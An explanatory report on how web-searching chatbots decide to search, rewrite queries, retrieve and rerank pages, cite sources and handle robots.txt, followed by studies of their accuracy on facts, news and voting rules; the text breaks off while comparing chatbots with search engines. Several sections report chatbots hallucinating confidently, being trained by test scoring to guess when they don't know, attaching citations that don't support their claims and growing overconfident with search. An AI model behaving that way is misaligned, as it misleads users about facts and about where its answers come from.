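# Chatbots that search the web and their expected effect on search engines

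## What is a chatbot that searches the web, and how does it differ from a search engine?

A web-searching chatbot answers a question by looking up web pages and writing a response based on them, usually with citations. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. A search engine such as Google or Bing traditionally returns a ranked list of links for the user to read through.

Microsoft (2023) gave a good example of the difference when it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing: "Will the Ikea Klippan loveseat fit into my 2019 Honda Odyssey?" Probably no web page answers that exact question, so someone using a search engine would look up the measurements of the sofa and the van and compare them. A web-searching chatbot is meant to look up both, compare them, and reply with a paragraph.

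### What a search engine does

Most of a search engine's work happens before anyone types a query. Google's guide for website owners divides this work into crawling, indexing and serving results. Crawlers are programs that fetch web pages. There is no central registry of the web, so they find new pages mainly by following links from pages Google already has. Site owners can tell crawlers not to fetch their pages, and pages behind a login may be inaccessible. Google then analyses the text, images and video on each page, groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group. It may store this information in its index, the searchable copy of the web that it uses to find pages when someone types a query. Google says its index holds hundreds of billions of pages, but it does not guarantee that any particular page will be included.

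When a user enters a query, the engine searches this index and ranks the matching pages. Google ranks them using hundreds of factors, including the user's location, language and device, so a search for bicycle repair shops gives different results in Paris and Hong Kong. These organic results are ranked by relevance, and Google does not accept payment to rank a page higher. Users search for free, and Google makes its money from sponsored results, which appear in a separate space on the same page. Advertisers usually pay for them by the click.

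In conventional search, a user types a query and gets back a ranked list of links. When the user follows a link, the website receives a referral. A search in which the user opens no link is called a zero-click search. Such searches are older than chatbots. Search engines had long answered sums and weather queries on the results page, and by 2014 they were also showing short extracts copied from high-ranking pages. But an extract can only repeat what a single page contains, so it doesn't help with the loveseat.

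### What a language model does, and why it invents facts

A chatbot uses a language model to write. Developers train the model on a very large body of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly, one word or piece of a word at a time. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are often billions of numbers. Whatever the model retains from the text is spread across those numbers, not stored as pages it can look up.

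One consequence is that the model goes out of date, because its training data stop at some point and omit later events. In *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the announcement of its first add-on tools for ChatGPT, OpenAI acknowledged that training data were the only information a model could learn from and could be out of date. The model also has no separate entries that a developer could simply correct.

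The other consequence is that chatbots make things up, which is usually called hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each confidently gave a wrong title and a wrong year, and the three years were all different.

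Kalai and colleagues explain language models' errors statistically. They consider the task of sorting a set of statements, half of them valid and half random errors. Any language model can do this by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. They proved that a freshly trained model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice the rate at which it would missort statements this way. (The bound has correction terms, which are small when possible errors far outnumber valid statements and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.) Spelling is easy to sort because it follows patterns, but birthdays are hard because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and the right one can't be worked out from the name. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at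 least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, and developers do train models further after the first stage, partly so that they make things up less often. Kalai and colleagues say the problem persists because of how models are tested. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can only help the score. Of two otherwise similar models, the one that always guesses will rank above the one that admits uncertainty, so developers who tune their models to such tests train them to guess when they don't know.

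### Joining the two

Retrieval-augmented generation is the technique of giving a language model documents found for the question, so that it writes from them as well as from what it learned in training. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which aimed to address three weaknesses of language models: they could not easily expand or revise what they had stored, gave little insight into where an answer came from, and hallucinated.

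Their system had two memories. One was the parameters of a language model. The other was an index of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of up to a hundred words. A component called the retriever turned the question and every passage into lists of numbers, so that a passage likely to answer the question would score as a close match, and it picked out the best few. The language model then read the question together with each of these passages. In the simpler version of the system, the probability of an answer was a weighted sum over the retrieved passages:

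p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The first factor measures how well the passage matches the question, and the second measures how likely the model is to produce that answer given the passage. An answer scores highly if well-matched passages make it likely. The system's operators could update it by replacing the index with a newer one, without changing the language model.

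A language model that retrieves pages can still draw on what it learned in training. When the system of Lewis and colleagues wrote a quiz clue that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*, a retrieved passage influenced the first word of the title, but its influence then faded. The model could finish the title from its own parameters. This was harmless here, but it means that an AI answer (any answer that a language model writes from retrieved pages) can contain statements that come from none of those pages, without marking them. A statement is grounded, in the strict sense, only if the pages cited for it fully support it. Google uses "grounding" more loosely, as another name for retrieval-augmented generation, in which its ranking systems fetch pages from the ordinary search index and a model writes a response from them.

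### From laboratory to product

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) came much closer to searching the web than systems limited to a fixed index of Wikipedia. OpenAI gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only browser connected to Bing. The model could send a query, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back or quote a passage. Each quotation went into a list of references, and when browsing ended the model wrote its answer from the question and that list. It learned to use the browser from about 6,000 human demonstrations, and the researchers then used about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers to favour the better ones. The references were mainly for the people comparing answers, who would otherwise have had to research each question themselves to judge accuracy. Without references, users of today's chatbots would face much the same problem.

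Perplexity, a start-up, launched one of the first public products in 2022, a service that summarised web pages in real time instead of listing them, according to Nieman Lab's *AI search engine Perplexity launches revenue sharing with six news publishers* (2024). Quartz treats the numbered citations in its answers as the feature that distinguishes it from a ranked list of links. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 without web access. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched the new Bing, which combined its search index with an OpenAI model and cited its sources. Google had announced a rival chatbot, Bard, the day before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft unveils new AI-powered upgrade for Bing search engine with OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2023).

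ChatGPT got a browser in March 2023, as one of the plugins OpenAI offered to a small group of users. It too used Bing's search results. OpenAI released a fuller version on 31 October 2024, which it announced in *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024). Paying subscribers got it first, followed by everyone with an account on 16 December and people without an account on 5 February 2025. It used results from outside search providers and material that news publishers and other partners supplied directly.

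The distinction between chatbots and search engines was becoming less clear by August 2026. That month, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*).

### The three forms in use in late 2026

AI answers now reach people in three main ways, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to the others.

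A separate chatbot has its own website or app. In late 2026 the main ones are ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and Anthropic's Claude. Researchers comparing AI answers tend to pick from this group. *User First Intelligence* (2026) covers the first four alongside Google's search features, and *Navigating the Shift* (2026) includes Claude. A separate chatbot searches the web only for some requests. ChatGPT runs a search when the question seems to call for one or when the user asks for it. It handles many other requests, such as rewriting a letter, without searching, so the number of chatbot conversations can't be used as the number of searches.

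An AI Overview is an AI answer that Google places on some of its search results pages, normally above the links. The user has typed a conventional query and may not have wanted a chatbot. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, an Overview appears only when Google's systems determine that it adds something to the usual results, and often none appears. Other search engines show similar summaries. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) examines those on Baidu, Sogou and the Chinese version of Bing, and distinguishes them from both the engines' ranked results and language models working without retrieval.

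AI Mode is Google's conversational search interface. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI Mode*, describes it as a separate tab, next to Images, Videos and Shopping, where generated prose replaces the ranked list and the user can ask follow-up questions. It may run many related searches for a single request. Using it is close to using a separate chatbot. It is easy to confuse with Gemini, which is the name of both Google's chatbot and the family of models behind AI Mode and AI Overviews.

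Google has been making its two search features less separate. Some AI Overviews now open at full length with a box for follow-up questions that leads to AI Mode, as Kerns (2026) reported in August in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*. By late November, a button on Google's homepage switched between ordinary search and AI Mode, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*.

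### Why people expected a threat to search engines

With conventional search, the owner of the van might type two or three queries about the loveseat and open several pages, and every results page has room for sponsored links from furniture shops and car dealers. A chatbot replaces these steps with one reply, so the search engine loses the queries, the clicks and the chance to show advertisements. Shi and colleagues point out that a model without web access is useful for sums and drafting text, but people would still need a search engine for today's news or the current price of a sofa. Web access therefore lets chatbots compete for shopping questions, which advertisers have an obvious reason to pay for. A search engine can respond with its own AI answers, but users satisfied by these answers also have less reason to click on anything, sponsored or not. Websites stand to lose income too, because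 fewer visits mean fewer advertisements seen, as Negreiro describes in *Search engines in times of Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament.

People who search do not always want an answer. Shi and colleagues distinguish searches for information, which a chatbot can supply directly, from searches for something available only on a particular site, such as a video or a discussion. A chatbot can also add a search instead of replacing one, by introducing a topic or source that the user then looks up on Google.

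## How does such a chatbot find, read and cite web pages?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot on Friday, 4 December 2026, "Is the city museum open this Monday?" The correct answer is no. Of the two relevant web pages, one is the museum's own visitor page, which lists "Tuesday to Sunday, 10 to 5. Closed on Mondays." under "Winter hours, from 1 November" and, further down, "Every day, 10 to 6." under "Summer hours". The other is a tourist guide, last updated in 2023, which contains the sentence "The city museum is open every day, Mondays included."

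The museum and both pages in this example are invented. The question is among the easiest to ask a chatbot, but every step between the question and the reply can still introduce a mistake.

Companies publish only parts of how their products work, so outsiders have to infer the rest. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about American home internet services to models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. They did this 13 times over 11 days, through the companies' interfaces for software developers. These interfaces return the search queries the model wrote and, for ChatGPT, the ranked list of pages that came back. The models were small (GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite), and the consumer apps may behave differently.

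### Deciding whether to search

The chatbot's software gives the language model the conversation so far, usually today's date, and a description of the tools available. The model can then either start answering or write a search request, which the software carries out.

The chatbot should search here, because opening hours change and its training text stops at an earlier date. If it answers from memory, it may draw on years of text from when the museum opened daily and reply "Yes" without a citation.

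In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, Zhang, He and Yao (2026) analysed chatbot responses to 602 prompts. Among the prompts with usable records, ChatGPT searched the web for 98.6%, Google's AI answers for 99.7% and Perplexity for all of them. The prompts came from a project on how chatbots choose citations, so these rates are a poor guide to how often chatbots search in everyday use.

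The small ChatGPT model that Chen and Koudas studied was less consistent. Of the 58,590 answers they had collected from it over 90 days, 31% had no citation. The most likely reason is often that the model had not searched. For questions where it skipped the search in their later test, 83% of the collected answers had no citation, compared with 7% for questions where it searched.

### Rewriting the question

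"This Monday" is a poor search term because a page about the museum's hours is unlikely to contain it. The model has to work out which date and city the user means, here 7 December 2026 and the museum's city, and then write queries that suit an index, such as "city museum opening hours December 2026", "city museum winter hours" and "city museum open Mondays". It sends only these queries to the index.

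A model that has the wrong date or city will search for the wrong thing, even if it searches well. The wording of a query can also bias the results. For example, "city museum open Mondays" shares more words with the outdated guide than with the museum's page.

Google calls running several related queries at once "query fan-out". In its example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might also search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT wrote about four queries per question, phrased tersely like those people type into a search box, and kept only 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries and a brand that the user had not mentioned to 28%. Gemini wrote about three fuller sub-questions that stayed closer to the original.

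The brands in the model's search queries depended heavily on its memory. Chen and Koudas asked the model, without search, which brands it would recommend for each question. Its queries included a brand in 67% of cases if it had recommended that brand, and in 11% if it hadn't. So an answer still partly depends on the model's memory when it searches, because memory influences the queries.

A chatbot can also turn the same question into different search queries each time it is asked. When ChatGPT was given the same question twice on the same day, the two sets of queries overlapped by only 2.7%, and the cited pages by 15%. Two people who ask the same question within an hour of each other may therefore get answers from different pages.

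### Finding candidate pages

The software sends each query to an index, which returns a list of candidate pages. The index can match them by keyword or by meaning, and many systems do both and merge the results.

For keyword matching, the index stores a list of the pages on which each word occurs, much like the index of a book. A page scores points for every query word it contains, and rare words count for more than common ones. In its simplest form:

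score(query, page) = Σ log₁₀(N / n)

The sum covers the query words that appear on the page. N is the number of pages in the index, and n is the number containing the word. Suppose the index holds a million pages, of which 10,000 contain "museum", 100,000 contain "open" and 100,000 contain "Monday" or "Mondays". Then "museum" adds 2 points to a page's score, and the other two words add 1 point each. The tourist guide contains all three and scores 4. The museum's page has "museum" and "Mondays" but not "open", and scores 3. A widely used refinement of this method, BM25, also raises the score somewhat for repeated words and adjusts for page length.

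Keyword matching fails when the page and the query use different words for the same thing, such as "shut" and "closed". Embeddings deal with this. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retriever that Lewis and colleagues built worked this way. A common measure of how close two embeddings are is cosine similarity:

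similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Multiplying each number in the question's list by the number in the same position in the page's list, then adding up the products, gives q · p. If the two lists are pictured as arrows in space, |q| and |p| are the arrows' lengths, and dividing by them makes the result depend only on the angle between the arrows. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

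Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the question is (3, 4), the guide is (6, 8), the museum's page is (4, 3) and a page about parking fees is (4, −3). The guide scores 50/50, or 1. The museum's page scores 24/25, or 0.96, and the parking page scores 0.

With these invented figures, both methods rank the outdated guide first, which can easily happen in practice. Both measure whether a page is about the question, not whether it is correct. Embeddings are especially prone to this problem because "open on Mondays" and "closed on Mondays" are about the same subject and tend to get similar numbers.

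In Chen and Koudas's data, a page's position in ChatGPT's list correlated more with similarity of meaning (0.20) than with shared keywords (0.08). Both correlations were weak, so most of the ordering came from signals the researchers could not observe. For the same queries, 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50, and 99% from Bing's top 30.

### Reranking

Searching a large index has to be quick, so the first pass compares the query with word lists and embeddings that the system computed in advance. A slower model, called a reranker, then takes the question together with one candidate page at a time and scores how well the page answers it. Because the reranker has to run once for every candidate, it gets only the best few dozen from the first pass and cannot recover a page that the first pass missed.

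A reranker, or the ranking rules around it, may also use a page's date and publisher. This should move the museum's page above the guide, which may otherwise stay on top because "open every day, Mondays included" looks like a direct reply to the question. The reranking step then passes on a shorter list in a new order.

For each question, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages on average and cited three. It was much more likely to cite higher-ranked pages, citing 44% of those ranked first, 12% of those ranked sixth to tenth and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth.

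Some of this is because better pages rank higher, but position also has an effect. Chen and Koudas showed the models eight real sources for each of 100 questions, in eight different orders. ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of its answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited it at nearly the same rate in every position. If the guide were mistakenly ranked first, a model like ChatGPT's would therefore be somewhat more likely to cite it just because of its position.

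### A stored copy or the live page

The system now has a list of addresses and needs the text of those pages. It can use the copy in its index or fetch the page from the museum's server while the user waits.

The stored copy is quick to retrieve, but it is only as recent as the crawler's last visit. Google tells site owners that recrawling a page can take from several days to several months. If a crawler last visited the museum's page on 20 October, before the staff put up the winter hours, the stored copy shows only "Every day, 10 to 6". It then agrees with the guide, and both give the wrong hours for 7 December.

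A live fetch would find the winter hours, but the user has to wait for the museum's server to respond, and the fetch may fail because the site is down, requires a login or blocks automated visitors. A simple fetching program also doesn't run scripts, so it misses the text that some pages load with them. Even a "live" fetch may return a cached copy, since Google notes that some of its crawlers and fetchers reuse them.

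A stored index lets a system search billions of pages at once, whereas a live fetch retrieves one page whose address the system already has. A chatbot that fetches pages live therefore still needs an index, or an address from the user, to find them. It makes sense to find a page, such as a museum's, through the index and then fetch it live if the question depends on current information.

### Crawlers and robots.txt

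AI companies use programs to fetch web pages to gather training text, build a search index, or answer one user's request. OpenAI and Anthropic run a separately named program for each purpose, so a site owner can treat them differently. Google uses the word "crawler" only for programs that work through websites automatically, and calls a program that makes a single request for a user a "fetcher".

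| Company | Training | Search index | One user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User (robots.txt may not apply) |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User (follows robots.txt) |
| Google | Google-Extended (a name for use in robots.txt, not a separate crawler) | Googlebot | Google-Agent and others (generally ignore robots.txt) |

Robots.txt is a text file at the top level of a website, in which the owner tells crawlers what they may fetch. Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994, and Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, set it out as a proposed internet standard. The museum's file might look like this:

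```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /staff/
```

The first group is a request that GPTBot fetch nothing. The asterisk stands for every crawler the file does not name, and these may fetch anything except the staff pages. If two rules in a group conflict, the one with the longer matching path applies, so adding "Allow: /staff/contact" to the second group would let these crawlers fetch that one page.

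Under the standard, crawlers may fetch everything if the server replies that the file does not exist. If the server has an internal error, they must assume that the whole site is off limits, at least for a time. A server error at the museum could therefore keep its new hours out of an index.

A program that ignores the file's rules can still download the page. Koster and colleagues note that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

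The companies differ most over whether robots.txt applies when a program fetches a page for a single user. Anthropic says all three of its programs follow robots.txt, so the museum can keep Claude from reading its page even when a user asks about it. OpenAI says the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a user initiates the visit. Its documentation said that ChatGPT-User would comply until 9 December 2025, when the company removed that wording, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Google gives the same reason for exempting its user-triggered fetchers, which include Google-Agent. Google's agents use it to navigate websites and act for users. Google's *Changelog* lists it as new in March 2026.

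Google's controls are harder to follow than the other two companies' because Googlebot's index serves both ordinary results and AI answers. According to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, disallowing Google-Extended keeps a site's pages out of training and grounding for the Gemini chatbot but has no effect on AI Overviews. Google's *Search generative AI control* describes a separate setting, so far available to some site owners, that removes a site from AI Overviews and AI Mode without changing its ordinary ranking. This setting does not affect training.

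A site owner who only wants to refuse training can easily block too much. If the museum disallows everything under the asterisk in its robots.txt file, it also blocks search crawlers that the file doesn't name, and a chatbot may have to rely on the tourist guide instead of the museum's own site.

A draft standard published on 30 October 2026 is meant to make it easier for website owners to refuse AI training. The owner adds a new name, which no actual crawler uses, to the site's robots.txt file and writes "Disallow" under it to show that the pages should not be used for training. Crawlers may still fetch the pages. Anthropic has begun to recognise the signal, Microsoft will do so from 1 February 2027, Google intends to in early 2027, and OpenAI aims to in the coming months. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google will also apply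 the signal to grounding in Gemini. A museum that used it to refuse training could therefore also stop being a source for Gemini's answers.

### Cutting pages into passages

A web page contains menus, notices and other text that has nothing to do with the question, and every word the model reads adds time and expense. The software usually removes as much of this text as it can, splits the rest into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, scores each passage against the question and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It may do the removing and splitting when it builds the index or after a live fetch.

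Splitting a correct page in the wrong place can make it misleading. Suppose one passage of the museum's page ends with the heading "Summer hours" and the next begins "Every day, 10 to 6." The second passage now looks like a statement of the current hours, on a museum page updated last month. This is worse than the tourist guide, which at least has an old date to arouse suspicion.

Developers reduce the risk by letting passages overlap or by attaching the page's title and headings to each one. They can also give the model the whole page, but this costs more. Some website owners have started cutting their pages into small pieces to suit AI systems. Google advises against this because its systems can find the relevant part of a page that covers several topics.

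### Writing the answer

The model now receives the question, the date and a set of passages, each with a label and usually a web address, along with instructions to base its answer on the passages. It generates text the same way it would without a search, but the passages make some continuations much more likely than others.

Suppose the model receives passages from both of the original pages, with "Closed on Mondays" in the museum's and "open every day, Mondays included" in the guide's. The model has to resolve the conflict while writing, because no separate component does so. It can use whatever clues remain, such as the museum's web address or the guide's date. If earlier steps removed those clues, it has little basis for choosing between the two passages.

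The chatbot can also combine information from the two pages. In the answer "Yes, the museum is open on Monday from 10 to 5", Monday comes from the guide and the hours come from the museum's winter timetable. Each page contains only part of that claim.

At this point, too, the model can draw on what it learned in training. Chen and Koudas found that when ChatGPT mentioned a brand the user hadn't named, no cited page contained the brand's name in 46% of cases. In a paragraph drawn from the museum's page, the model might likewise add from memory that the museum is free on the first Sunday of the month.

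### Attaching citations

A system can attach citations while it writes or after it has finished. In the first method, the model writes a passage's label next to the sentence based on it, and the software turns the label into a link. The model can write the wrong label, or write only one label for a sentence that draws on two passages. A sentence saying that a place is closed on Mondays might then link to a guide that says it is open that day.

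In the second method, the system writes the answer first, then compares each sentence with the retrieved passages and links to the closest match. It may run a new search to find one. The link then shows that a similar page exists, but not that the sentence came from it. If the model had answered "Yes" from memory, a search for support would find the guide, and the system would cite it even though the answer was an outdated guess.

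WebGPT, an early browsing system from OpenAI, collected its quotations before writing its answer. Google says only that its models identify more supporting pages while they generate a response.

Invented links have become rare, at least in Chen and Koudas's tests, where all 22,315 addresses that ChatGPT cited had come from its own searches. A real page may still not support the sentence that cites it, and researchers have measured this problem at length.

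### Searching in a loop

In the process described so far, the model writes its queries once, before seeing any results, and uses whatever they return. In agentic search, it works in a loop. After reading the results, the model writes another query, requests a page or starts its answer, and the software adds any new results or pages to the model's input. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches a limit set by the developer. Chen and Koudas saw a simple form of this in ChatGPT, which often ran a second search for companies named in the first set of results.

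Suppose the first search for the museum returns the guide and the stored copy from October. Both list the museum as open every day, so a model that stopped there would give a wrong answer and cite two sources for it. A better-trained model might check further because of the guide's date, fetch the museum's live page and find the winter hours. It might then search for a special opening on 7 December, find none, and answer that the museum is closed that day.

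The extra rounds of searching take time and can compound an early mistake. If the first search found a museum in the wrong city, later queries may only gather more detail about that museum.

Developers can teach this behaviour by example, as OpenAI did when WebGPT learned to browse from human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning lets the model find its own way of searching. Developers give it questions with known answers, let it make several attempts at each, and score the results. A common method compares each attempt with the others:

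advantage = reward of this attempt − average reward of all attempts at the question

Suppose the model tries the museum question four times. In one attempt, it opens the live page and answers "closed", which earns a reward of 1. In the other three, it stops at the guide and answers "open", which earns 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the queries and choices in the successful attempt more likely and those in the others less likely. It typically leaves the retrieved text out of the adjustment because the model did not write it.

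Nobody has to label the individual steps as good or bad, so the method is easy to apply to long searches. However, a useless query in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the decision to open the live page. The method also needs answers that stay correct, and "closed" is right in December but wrong in July. Questions about settled facts are therefore easier to use, but they give a model little practice in spotting outdated pages.

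The reward also affects when the model stops searching. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each search deducts 0.05, to discourage unnecessary searches. Three searches that lead to the right answer earn 0.85, more than the 0.5 that a blind guess at a yes-or-no question earns on average. If each search deducts 0.2, the same three searches earn only 0.4, and training will push the model towards guessing. Kalai and colleagues found a similar incentive to guess in tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance.

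## Does searching the web make a chatbot's answers more accurate?

Searching the web makes a chatbot's answers to short factual questions more accurate, often by a wide margin. The cleanest evidence comes from asking the same model the same questions with and without its search tool. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) compared four models from OpenAI and Anthropic this way, most recently in August 2026.

Kale used two sets of questions. The first has 783 questions about facts from before May 2024, such as who ran a certain company in 2021. The models' training text covers that period, so they could in principle answer without searching. The second has 288 questions in the present tense, such as who runs the company now. Kale chose questions whose answers had changed after the models' training ended, so the training text did not contain the current answers. The models could search up to twice per question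 or not at all, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched an accepted wording.

| Model | Older facts, search off | Older facts, search on | Recent changes, search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 85% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 75% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 91% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 87% | 66% |

Search raised accuracy on the older facts by 14 to 33 percentage points. The two smaller models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku, gained most because they had the lowest accuracy without it. GPT-5-mini with search was more accurate than GPT-5 without it.

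A search can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Claude Haiku searched the web for answers to 681 of the older questions. Searching corrected 295 answers it had got wrong from memory and made 33 correct answers wrong, or about nine corrections for every new mistake. Another 143 answers were wrong both times.

The models did worse on questions about recent changes. Even with search they missed three or four in ten, though without it they would have got every one wrong. Kale had picked widely reported changes that should appear in the first result or two of an ordinary search.

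### How much the gain varies

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) makes a similar comparison for longer answers, which each contain many claims. It includes results on FActScore, a test based on short biographies. Browsing reduced the share of claims that were false from 24.2% to 5.7% for an older model, o3, and from 3.7% to 1.0% for the slower "thinking" version of GPT-5. Both rates fell by about three quarters, although GPT-5 made far fewer errors than o3 even without browsing.

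The benefit also depends on how well a model searches. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment in which two small models answered French trivia questions with and without the same DuckDuckGo search tool. The newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved from 47% accuracy without search to 79% with it. Llama-3.1-8B started slightly higher, at 51%, but reached only 63%. Qwen probably improved more because it had more training in using tools and wrote better queries.

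Search improves accuracy more on some tasks than on others. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested models on the rules for shipping hazardous cargo and found that search helped most when the task was to look something up. Search raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score from 32.2% to 81.9%, at 45 times the cost. On one part of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 5.6 points while its cost rose 538-fold.

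Search has a less obvious drawback, which is that it makes models overconfident. Kale asked each model to state its confidence in every answer as a number from 0 to 1, and then measured how far these numbers were from the truth. The usual measure sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and adds up the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

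If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 70% of them are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2. On the older facts, turning search on increased the overall gap from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet and from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini. The models gave more correct answers, but their stated confidence became a worse guide to which ones were correct.

### Tests on the news

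News is harder than trivia because the facts change and several versions of a story stay online. The largest test so far came from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC in October 2025. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers. (The often-quoted total of more than 3,000 includes questions that individual broadcasters added.)

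The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common, affecting 31% of answers. Some of these made claims that the cited page did not support, and others gave no sources. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of answers, and 14% lacked important context. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, far more than the others, mostly because of its sourcing. The rate of significant accuracy problems was similar for all four chatbots, between 18% and 22%.

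The design probably made the results somewhat worse than an ordinary user would see. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which could steer a chatbot away from a better page elsewhere. The judges also worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers. But many of the errors were indisputable. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was the pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot made this error in an answer that also gave the date of Francis's death.

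The chatbots were already improving at that time. The BBC had run a smaller version of the test in December 2024. In the BBC's own sample, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell less, from 31% to 25%. The comparison may understate the improvement, because the BBC used paid versions of three of the four chatbots in the first round and free versions in the second. The models tested in both rounds are now old.

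The broadcasters also found that chatbots refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news websites, tested ten chatbots on false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, as the chatbots adopted web search, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero. Over the same period, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

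These figures imply that the share of questions handled correctly also rose, from 51% to 65%. Chatbots that used to decline questions about the previous day's events now answer them, sometimes incorrectly. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports NewsGuard's conclusion that chatbots had become more likely to spread falsehoods during breaking news. NewsGuard's figures can't show how much of this is due to search, because the models also changed during the year.

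### Tests on voting

Voting rules are a good test of search because they differ between American states, change often and have official answers. In June 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, tested six models with web search enabled on questions about ten states. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that 71% of the answers to ordinary voter questions in English were accurate and complete. Another 16% were accurate but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. The remaining 12% or so were outdated or wrong.

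GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models, from Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, scored between 61% and 66%. All six did worse in Spanish, and their average fell to 55%, mostly because the answers were less complete.

A second test, in October 2026, covered seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. Dewey Square Group ran it for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, and McQue (2026) reported it for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Of the answers on voting logistics, 13.9% were wrong or outdated. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 5.9% of answers contained a mistake that could have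 misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one in three voting questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. For one congressional district in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that the researchers had run part of the test through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the Claude website and got similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI objected to a separate experiment in McQue's story, in which NPR pressed chatbots to recommend candidates.

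ChatGPT was much more accurate than Claude on voting rules in both tests, even though different people wrote the questions and scored the answers. Kale also found ChatGPT more accurate on recent facts, but by a smaller margin. Knowing that a particular chatbot has a search tool therefore doesn't help much in predicting how accurate it will be.

### Are chatbots more accurate than search engines?

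The comparison that matters most for competition is between the accuracy of chatbots and search engines. It is difficult because a search engine does not give one answer that a researcher can mark right or wrong. Whether users end up with the right answer depends on which links they open and believe.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (July 2026), produced with NewsGuard, compared how often six chatbots with web access and four search engines failed to challenge false stories at all. Researchers gave each of them two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. One question asked neutrally whether the event had happened. The other assumed that it had, as in "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", about a historic site that Russia had shelled. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically.

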